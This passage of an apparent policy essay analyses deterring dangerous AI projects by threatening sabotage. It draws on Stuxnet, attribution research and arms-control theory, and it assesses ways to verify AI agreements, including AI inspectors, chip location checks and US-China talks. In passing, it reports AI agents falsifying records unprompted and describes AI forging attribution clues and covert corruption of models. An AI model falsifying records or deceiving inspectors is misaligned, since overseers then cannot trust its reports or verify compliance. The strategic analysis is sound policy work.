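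Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet failed if the attackers wanted to destroy all the centrifuges quickly, but may have succeeded if their aim was more limited. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to the most a cyberattack could achieve, but it does show how hard it can be to disable a plant, even with a weapon built for it. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay also concluded that such weapons are harder to build and easier to defend against than people generally assume.

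Nearly 18 years of covert sabotage delayed Iran's uranium enrichment but did not persuade Iran to stop. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. The following April, a sudden blackout hit the enrichment plant there. David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that, because Iran could easily have restored the electricity, the saboteurs probably wanted to wreck the centrifuges, which can shake themselves apart if they lose power abruptly. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than ever before. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Natanz openly.

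### Attacking a nuclear power

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them, so a threat of sabotage by one against the other is believable only if the country making it seems prepared to risk nuclear war.

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to hit that many to cripple a whole national industry, but fewer to stop a single project, since the largest training runs depend on a handful of sites. However, several American companies develop frontier models, so an attack on the leading one might only put another in the lead.

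Even a few attacks could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that, under its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim might see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended. He thinks attacks would seem less outlandish if the attacker and the victim were already fighting over Taiwan.

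A state that fears sabotage can deliberately make an attack riskier. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that placing assets near civilian populations makes escalation more likely if an enemy strikes them, which makes a threat to retaliate more believable. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would also make sabotage easier to threaten, so a government that wants MAIM to work should build in remote places, but one that wants to resist it has a reason to build near civilians.

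The attacker also faces a trade-off between threats that are believable and threats that would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 90% likely to attempt covert sabotage, which has a 30% chance of stopping the project, but only 10% likely to launch missiles, which have an 80% chance. Covert sabotage alone then gives the government a 27% chance of stopping the project. If the government is also 10% likely to launch missiles whenever covert sabotage has not stopped the project, the total rises to only about 33%. A target that reasons this way has little fear of missiles and can hope to survive covert sabotage.

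Hendrycks and Khoja expect mild sabotage to show that the attacker is willing to go further. But in his study of Stuxnet, Lindsay found that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning when fear of retaliation keeps the attacker from using more force. A victim could therefore take a cyberattack as evidence that its rival is instead afraid to go further.

China might not want to attack. Mueller describes a strategy in which China lets American companies reach AGI first and then tries to put the technology to better use. China would then prioritise espionage, and sabotage would only damage research it hoped to copy.

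### Whether a sabotaged state loses more than one that gives up

Iskander Rehman and his RAND co-authors, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the target might race even if it fully believes the threat. Halting its own AI development would leave it about as badly off as an attack would, because it would lose the programme either way. So it may as well continue and hope that no attack comes or that the attack fails.

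This objection is strongest if the rival demands an end to all advanced AI. Supporters of MAIM would let states keep the ordinary benefits of AI, which a state might also lose if it were attacked.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose ordinary AI is worth 30 to a state and superintelligence would be worth another 100, and ignore the cost of the research. The outcome depends on what the rival demands and what its sabotage destroys:

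| Rival's demand | What sabotage destroys | Value of holding back | Value of racing if sabotaged | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up all advanced AI | Everything | 0 | 0 | No chance below 100% is enough |
| Give up the dangerous project | Everything | 30 | 0 | More than 77% |
| Give up the dangerous project | Only that project | 30 | 30 | No chance below 100% is enough |

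In the middle row, racing is worth 130 if the state escapes sabotage and nothing if it does not. The state holds back if its chance of escape is below 30 in 130, or about 23%. In the bottom row, the objection applies again, because a state that loses only the forbidden project is as well off as if it had complied.

Precise sabotage that spares consumer services and hospital records reduces the risk of war, but it also reduces what the rival stands to lose by racing. The attacker would then have to rely on the rival's fear of wasting money on the project or of further escalation. A demand to stop building large data centres altogether would also weaken the threat, because a state that complied would have little left to sabotage.

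Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even against a state determined to reach superintelligence. If rivals reserve their most severe sabotage for an intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose a less risky route. Suppose a recursion would take one year and has an 80% chance of ending in sabotage, while research under human direction would take three years and has a 20% chance. The slower route is four times as likely to succeed, so the state should keep people in charge unless it values arriving two years earlier more than the better odds. Its rivals would gain two years and face less danger of a loss of control.

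They also argue that the threat raises a rival's costs, because protecting data centres uses up money that could have gone into research. They add that if the rival pays for the protection, ignores milder attacks and refuses inspections, other governments learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider stronger measures. However, better protection also makes later sabotage less likely to succeed, so the attacker may weaken its own threat by driving up its rival's costs. Protection is also weak evidence of hostility, because companies guard their data centres against criminals too, and Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience as a way to make conflict less likely.

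### How much the winner would gain

The threatened loss has to outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and Fearon thinks many people exaggerate that gain. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence would be unlikely to free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

Fearon's example is North Korea. It has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to force it to disarm. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that AI had made ten times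 richer could still lose to one that cared more about the result.

To escape this, a state would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop almost all of them from arriving. A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, it would have only about a 37% chance of succeeding. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys.

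Missile defence has a similar problem, because the other side can respond with decoys, with missiles that change course, or with weapons that are not delivered by missile. Fearon notes that American missile defences seem to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

If Fearon is right, states have much less to gain from racing, which makes a threat of sabotage more likely to be sufficient but less likely to be credible. In the earlier model of a state deciding whether to race, even the poorly informed rival deters that state once the prize falls from 100 to below 30. But a smaller prize also gives other states less reason to stop the race. A government that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it has little reason to risk a war over a foreign data centre.

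The combination is stable if both governments agree with him, because neither has much reason to race or to attack. It is less stable if their beliefs differ. A government that expected superintelligence to bring dominance could race against a rival that saw no danger and issued no threat. Or a government that expected to be conquered could attack the data centres of a rival that wanted only economic growth.

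Fearon has no answer to a superintelligence that could manipulate a country's leaders or nuclear officers, though he thinks this unlikely. He also offers no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone's interests, so a government could accept everything he says about dominance and still fear that a rival's recursion could lead to a loss of control.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's 25% forecast, described earlier, combines several of these uncertainties. It is the product of three probabilities: 70% for China fearing the loss of its power, 60% for sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and 60% for the United States backing down.

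He expects Chinese officials to pay more attention to AI as it improves, but thinks they may find talk of total dominance too futuristic. He finds the strategic case for sabotage strong, but thinks a government might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. He believes that a determined China could do serious damage without nuclear weapons, and that Americans would much rather negotiate than fight a major war.

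Delaney's figures also imply a one-in-six chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down, which is the situation most likely to lead to war. The probability that China sets American AI back is 42% (70% of 60%). That includes the 25% chance that the United States then backs down, which leaves a 17% chance that it refuses.

Although he presents the 25% as the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI, in his second step he counts only sabotage that has caused a delay. If the threat alone kept the United States from racing, China would have no reason to attack, and he would count this successful deterrence as a failure. The 25% is therefore closer to an estimate of how often China would coerce the United States by attacking it than of how often the threat alone would be enough.

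The total is also sensitive to small changes in the figures. It would be 39% if each figure were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower. A reader can't safely change just one figure, because they depend on each other. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response.

### Whether the victim has to know who did it

Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among the features that make nuclear deterrence work and that MAIM lacks. A country under nuclear attack knows whom to retaliate against. But an advanced AI system could imitate the coding style and communications of another country's hackers, and an attack by a swarm of autonomous systems might have no clear operator.

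Hendrycks and Khoja deny that MAIM needs attribution. A project's owner can fear sabotage without knowing which of several rivals will carry it out.

They are right about deterring a project, but governments would want sabotage to serve other purposes as well, and some of these require the victim to know more:

| Purpose | Must the victim recognise an attack? | Must it know what provoked the attack? | Must it know who attacked? |
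|---|---|---|---|
| To stop or delay a project | No | No | No |
| To deter a project in advance | It must expect one | It must know what to avoid | No |
| To signal that a project has crossed a line | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| To let the victim deter further sabotage | Yes | No | Yes |

Anonymity has a drawback even for deterrence in advance. A state that gives up a project wants to know that the attacks will end, and only the attacker can promise that. If the state cannot tell whether China, Russia or a criminal group is responsible, it does not know whose assurance to seek.

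### Deniable sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state can use mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim that attribution does not matter. The rival receives no message if it mistakes the damage for a fault, and even if it recognises an attack, it may guess the wrong reason for it when it does not know who was responsible.

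Faults are common enough in AI training to hide an attack. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly from hardware problems. Meta could not have inferred another government's view of its research from one more breakdown. Fearon similarly points out that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy or an ordinary defect caused the failure.

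A more serious failure would still be ambiguous. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance of sabotage in a given month, and that sabotage would certainly cause a major breakdown. Ordinary faults cause a major breakdown in 20% of months without sabotage. After a breakdown, the company should put the chance of sabotage at only about 21%, so its engineers would sensibly look for a faulty part first.

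Natanz shows how long the confusion can last. The early version of Stuxnet was apparently at work by late 2007. In November 2010, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) still described a "mysterious halt" to enrichment and asked whether Stuxnet had caused it. That month the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year before, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. The attackers may therefore have been breaking centrifuges for up to three years without communicating anything to Iran.

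Once Iran recognised the attack, it could easily work out the reason, because the UN Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that it stop enriching uranium. No comparable demand exists for AI, so an American laboratory that discovered sabotage might not know whether the attacker objected to its automated research, its military contracts or its commercial success.

A saboteur could privately explain the attack to the victim while denying it in public. The two governments could then avoid the public outrage that might push them towards war. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) argues that secret operations can send clear signals to an adversary that detects them. The victim would need some proof of who was responsible, since another state could claim the attack to gain influence. The most convincing proof would be details that only the saboteur knew, but these might also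 show the victim which weakness to repair.

### Identifying and deterring the saboteur

The victim's own investigation may reveal what the saboteur does not disclose. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, rejecting the common view that a case either can or cannot be solved. Technical specialists establish how the attack worked, other analysts reconstruct the wider operation and the kind of attacker behind it, and political leaders judge who was responsible and what to do about it. The result depends on the time and skill available, the attacker's mistakes, and the political stakes.

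The levels of attribution took different amounts of time for Stuxnet. Security companies worked out much of how the worm operated within months of its discovery in June 2010. The worm's complexity and close fit to the equipment at Natanz suggested that a state had built it. The most detailed public account of American and Israeli responsibility came only in June 2012, from journalists whose sources included officials.

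Investigators can identify an attacker much faster when the attack is obvious. Hackers crippled the computers of Sony Pictures in November 2014, and the US government publicly blamed North Korea 25 days later. False clues can complicate attribution, as Wildeford and Delaney fear. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces imitating North Korean hackers. Researchers exposed the forgery within weeks, but the United States did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible until October 2020. Advanced AI may produce better forgeries, but it will also help investigators detect them.

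A victim needs this evidence to deter further attacks. Suppose a government would gain 10 from sabotaging a rival's project and lose 40 if the rival retaliated. It should attack unless it expects at least a 25% chance of retaliation. That chance depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker and is sure enough to act. If the victim names the right culprit 50% of the time but retaliates in only 40% of those cases, the overall chance is 20%, which is too low to deter the attack.

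Mueller adds that retaliating in kind may not be enough. A state that is losing the AI race might gladly trade its own weaker project for the destruction of its rival's stronger one. The leading state would then have to threaten something its rival values more, and that threat would be harder to believe and more dangerous to carry out.

Better attribution would have mixed effects on MAIM. It would help the victim understand why someone had attacked it and whom to negotiate with. But the victim would also know whom to punish, and a government that expected punishment might not attack.

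Mueller notes that no state could bomb American data centres without the United States finding out who did it, and that attacks small or subtle enough to deny will often have limited effects. The main exception is the quiet corruption of a model, which does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. But an attacker that relies on this must keep the victim from noticing, so it cannot use the corruption to warn the victim to stop.

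## Arms-control theory and the prospects for inspection

Governments would have to guess less about each other's AI projects if they let each other inspect them. Rivals have occasionally accepted limits on battleships and nuclear missiles, and research on arms control helps explain when they do so and how they check on each other.

### Why rivals need to observe each other

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies share some interests. Neither side wants an accidental war, for example, or an expensive build-up that leaves the balance of power unchanged. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation that serves such interests, with or without a treaty.

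Enemies can cooperate on arms control without trusting each other, but each has to be able to check what the other is doing. A government that suspects its rival of cheating will soon abandon its own restraint. Schelling and Halperin thought the checks could be imperfect as long as they made cheating risky and revealed it before the cheat could gain much.

A limit that serves a common interest may still favour one side. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), governments negotiate to disarm, to make the military balance more stable or to gain an advantage, and the Nixon administration combined several of these aims in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If Washington proposed a limit on AI chips, Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the United States wanted to prevent a disaster or preserve its lead.

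Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why even states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. Weapons that one state buys to protect itself frighten its neighbours, who then buy more. The danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by building fortifications, and it gets early warning when a rival starts preparing to attack. Jervis thought states were in most danger when attack had the advantage and the two kinds of weapon looked alike.

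AI would favour attack over defence if superintelligence let the first state to build it disarm the others. Its offensive and defensive uses are also hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair a network or break into it. A government that automated AI research only because it feared a rival's AI would look just like one that wanted to dominate.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

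In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors learn about more than the forbidden weapons, and a rival can use what they learn in an arms race or a war. This is their explanation for why arms control is rare even though a state can address fears of cheating by letting inspectors in to prove its compliance.

A workable deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The watching state needs enough transparency to catch cheating, and the watched state needs to remain secure despite what it reveals. In a version of their model that leaves out the discounting of future gains, a state complies if

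[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the benefit of the deal, which the state forfeits if its rival finds out.

Suppose that G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10. A state with a 10% chance of success per period will comply if monitoring detects at least 44% of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 15%, monitoring has to detect 76%. Faster programmes therefore require closer inspection, which would make an intelligence recursion harder to limit. The formula also assumes that everyone notices when a state succeeds. If the state could keep its success secret, as it might with a superintelligence, the required detection rate in the first case would rise from 44% to 56%.

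The need for security limits how closely a state can be inspected. In a hypothetical case, counting chips would catch 44% of attempts to cheat, but catching 76% would require reading a laboratory's code and internal messages. The chip count would reveal little that a rival could not learn in other ways, whereas the code and messages would help it copy the research or break into the network. The two governments might then agree to limit the slower programme but not the faster one. Coe and Vaynman calculate that if inspection revealed nothing useful to a rival, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could monitor each other as closely as necessary.

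Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because he feared a coup, whereas the Iraq Survey Group thought he was bluffing Iran. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors who searched his palaces thoroughly enough to rule out a weapons programme would have learned how his guards protected him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and a government could make the same mistake about an AI company that was only guarding its trade secrets.

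States also refuse inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed general arms inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise of protection. A government whose AI companies were further behind than its rivals believed would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

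Under MAIM the trade-off is especially severe because a state that catches its rival cheating is supposed to respond with sabotage. An inspector who tours a data centre can learn where its power, cooling and networks are most vulnerable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to stay vulnerable, but a state still has to decide how much to help potential attackers.

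Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less risky where civilian companies own the sites, few other secrets are nearby and a free press already reports on the country. By those standards, inspection is less risky for the United States than for China. The risk to the United States would grow if its armed forces came to depend on the same data centres as its commercial laboratories.

### Missiles that satellites could count

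States avoid the trade-off when they can check a limit without entering each other's territory. After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and journalists could see them. They did not limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but agreed to a similar deal in 1972. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos. Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or other national means of verification, or obstruct them through deliberate concealment.

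The United States and the Soviet Union limited only what they could observe. The missile agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not detect, and both sides went on to add warheads. A treaty that limited only the size of data centres would leave a similar gap, since each centre could produce more research as algorithms improved.

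A rule against concealment would be a fairly easy first step for AI. Governments could promise to leave cooling equipment uncovered and not to put large data centres underground. This would preserve outsiders' current ability to estimate capacity, but it would not help them find out what the machines were doing.

Satellites were not enough to monitor the intermediate-range missiles that the superpowers banned in 1987, because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, sometimes at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit missile sites anywhere at any time. It later realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At one factory they used a sensor that detected the banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted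 ones. Coe and Vaynman consider these changes to the inspections essential to the agreement. Both governments came to think the inspections were safe enough, though they were still debating them after agreeing on the missile limits.

### Why AI may lie in a dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies are so much easier to control than others. *Dual Use Deception* defines distinguishability as how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which affects how much else inspectors see when they look. The two properties can combine in four ways:

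| | Narrow use (low integration) | Wide use (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Missiles in silos | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Uranium enrichment | Biotechnology, AI |

Missiles in silos are the easiest weapons to limit, because states can count them by satellite and they have few connections to the rest of the economy. Ships are essential to both trade and war, but battleships are easy to tell from cargo vessels, so states can monitor warships without searching every port.

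A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. This is fairly safe for the inspected country because, as Vaynman and Volpe note in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's other forces.

Biotechnology is much harder to inspect. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may be in a factory full of commercial secrets. Soviet scientists exploited this ambiguity at Biopreparat. According to the article, ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls, also helped stop states from adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

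Vaynman and Volpe call this last combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and they put AI in it. An algorithm that organises a supply chain can also coordinate attack drones. To rule out military use, inspectors might need to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using the model, and few governments or companies would show these to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear plants.

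They are describing AI as a whole, but some parts of it are easier to inspect. A building with 100,000 advanced chips is large, expensive and hard to mistake for a warehouse. Limiting such buildings would be more like limiting warships than banning military algorithms. The dead zone is a much bigger problem for a red line at intelligence recursion, because automated AI research uses the same buildings, chips and models as ordinary commercial work.

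### An AI cartel

Governments can sometimes make military and civilian technologies distinguishable even when the technologies are naturally alike. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in remote underground silos so they could survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel to carry heavier loads. These differences made the missiles easy to identify, although nobody had planned them for that purpose.

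Vaynman and Volpe want a small group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, to deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could put a cryptographic mark on military AI systems, run them on separate hardware and require explanations of the systems' decisions that people can follow. They would audit one another and withhold military AI from states that did not adopt the same standards.

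Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. Governments could attract AI companies in a similar way, by buying military systems only from those that met the cartel's standards.

The cartel would do less for MAIM than for arms control in general. It would help outsiders recognise an AI-guided missile, but a civilian laboratory could start an intelligence recursion without building anything that needed a military mark. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel would work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long, if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals, and if membership did not expose important corporate secrets. Supporters of MAIM fear that a short lead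 could be decisive, which would make the temptation to cheat too great for the cartel to work. If a short lead would not be decisive, there is less need for MAIM.

Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial competition will keep breakthroughs fairly visible, but the clearest signs of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 were in models it had not released.

### What inspectors could check

Two detailed studies published in 2025 examine how states might verify agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues at RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations, and the layers failed independently, only about 1.6% of violations would escape all six.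 However, much of the equipment had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology.

Governments could give each other a list of their large data centres, with the location, owner, power supply and number of chips at each. They could start almost immediately, because they can already check much of this using satellite images and public records. At present, a secret data centre might belong to a company hiding it from competitors. If governments agreed to declare every large data centre, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever its machines were doing, so a rival would not have to work out their purpose. The list would also help a saboteur choose targets, though most of the largest sites are already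 public knowledge.

Inspectors could visit a declared site, count its chips and put tamper-evident seals on them. If someone later broke the seals on 1% of the chips, checking about 300 chips at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a broken seal, even at a site with 100,000 chips. This method depends more on trained inspectors and a treaty than on new technology. It would reveal the building's layout and equipment to inspectors, and it would not show what the chips do between visits.

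A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server's signal must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a device nearer the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind.

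Location checks expose very little, but Beijing may not see them that way. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in its chips, which the company denied having. American software would also cover a shrinking share of China's computing power if Chinese companies switched to domestic chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it could buy under licence. China would therefore have to build location checks into its own chips.

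Inspectors could also check what the chips have been computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model's weights during training. The developer later explains how it got from each record to the next, and inspectors repeat parts of the calculation on machines they trust. If the developer's account were false for 5% of the parts, repeating 60 chosen at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding an error.

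This could show that a training run was no larger than the developer claimed. To be sure the developer had not left out a second run, inspectors would also need to monitor all the chips or the cables between them. They would need a place where they could repeat the work without either government spying on it. Even then they would have trouble recognising an intelligence recursion, because an AI agent that designs experiments for its developer uses chips in much the same way as one that writes software for a customer.

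**AI inspectors that reveal only a verdict.** To tell those two agents apart, someone has to read what they write. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope AI can do this without exposing secrets. Shumailov and colleagues describe a general version of the idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). Two parties agree on a model and give it confidential material. The model returns only the kind of answer they have authorised and retains nothing else. An AI inspector could read a laboratory's records and report only whether people were still directing the research. The missile sensor of 1987 applied the same principle to a much simpler question.

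An AI inspector would reveal the least secret information relative to what it could establish, but it is also the furthest from being ready. Both governments would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the model or the machine running it. They would also have to limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million. The laboratory could try to mislead the inspector with false records, and its AI agents might falsify records without being asked, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

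**Embedded evaluators.** Human experts could work inside a laboratory for months, interview its staff and test unreleased models. METR did this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured. This is the only one of these methods that has already given outsiders some evidence of how close a laboratory is to a recursion. But METR had the company's consent, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and the result was still uncertain. METR is also an American organisation, so Beijing would have little reason to trust its findings.

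Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security by seeing everything a state does and telling its rival only whether the state is complying. Evaluators from a neutral country could do this for AI if both governments trusted them to keep secrets and report violations. The CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq would make that trust harder to build. The risk of theft would too, since a rival might value a leading laboratory's methods more than the plans of a single missile factory.

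The methods that are nearly ready can check how many chips a state has and where they are. The methods that could identify a recursion either depend on unproven technology or require a laboratory to open its work to people its government may not trust.

### Whether the threat can produce the inspections

Abecassis objects that the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. The objection still holds, because making the threat seems to require the knowledge that inspectors would supply.

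Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments suggest that a rival could break this circle by starting with rough information and an ambiguous threat, and using them to obtain better information. They think foreign spies can already get into most laboratories, and that a threat can work without a precise red line.

A poorly informed rival might even give a harmless state a stronger reason to cooperate. In the earlier model, such a rival had a 30% chance of mistakenly sabotaging a state that was holding back. Sabotage means a loss of 40, so the state's expected loss is 12. If inspection reduced the chance to 5%, the expected loss would fall to 2. The state should let inspectors in as long as the secrets they might learn are worth less than 10 to it.

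A rival can also make its threat depend on whether the state admits inspectors, which it can easily observe even without knowing what is happening in a laboratory. This answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the threat harder to believe, because the rival would have to seem willing to attack a nuclear power's data centres without good evidence that they were dangerous.

Iraq did readmit inspectors in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded four months later anyway. A government that remembers this may doubt that admitting inspectors would keep it safe.

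Refusing inspection is also weak evidence of racing while inspection remains unusual. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is racing, and that a racing state would refuse inspection 90% of the time. If half of all harmless states would also refuse, to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the probability that the rival is racing to only about 9%. If inspection became so routine that only 5% of harmless states refused, a refusal would raise that probability to about 49%.

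An inspection regime could begin with measures that reveal little, such as lists of data centres and counts of chips. Spies and satellites can already check these to some extent, and states without a destabilising project have few reasons to refuse them. Once these measures were routine, a refusal would be more suspicious, and governments could ask for closer inspection.

This circular problem is harder to escape if governments begin with the recursion itself, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Spies may lose their access just as a laboratory approaches a recursion, and inspectors could replace them only by gaining access to the laboratory's most valuable secrets. Negotiations could also take too long, since a recursion might last months and the United States and the Soviet Union took seven years to get from their first talks on intermediate-range missiles to a treaty. Threats and espionage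 could help to start inspections if governments used them years in advance, but they would be a poor substitute for inspections if none were yet in place.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI but have not announced any plans for inspection. They held their first official dialogue on the subject under the current trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in November that Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

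Later in September, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel through which each government could tell the other about AI incidents. They did not conclude a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

A channel of this kind could prevent some false alarms. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. Even with a channel, Washington could pass on only what the company involved had already discovered. The investor Stephen Wu, also quoted in the article, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. If the definition is loose, a government could comply without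 disclosing a recursion, because a recursion might not count as an incident.

On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Shared testing methods would help any future inspectors, because the two sides would at least agree on what a result meant, but letting a rival test an unreleased model would be a much larger step.

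Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

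Neither government could easily check that promise, because an officer who studies a recommendation may leave the same record as one who approves it without thinking. The promise also concerns the military use of AI, so a civilian laboratory could fully automate its research without breaking it.

Trump's position on wider rules is unclear. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that he told other leaders in Shenzhen the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. That week his administration also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. This could make it harder to run a secret Chinese project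 in a foreign data centre, but it may also strengthen Beijing's suspicion that Washington's real aim is to stay ahead.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

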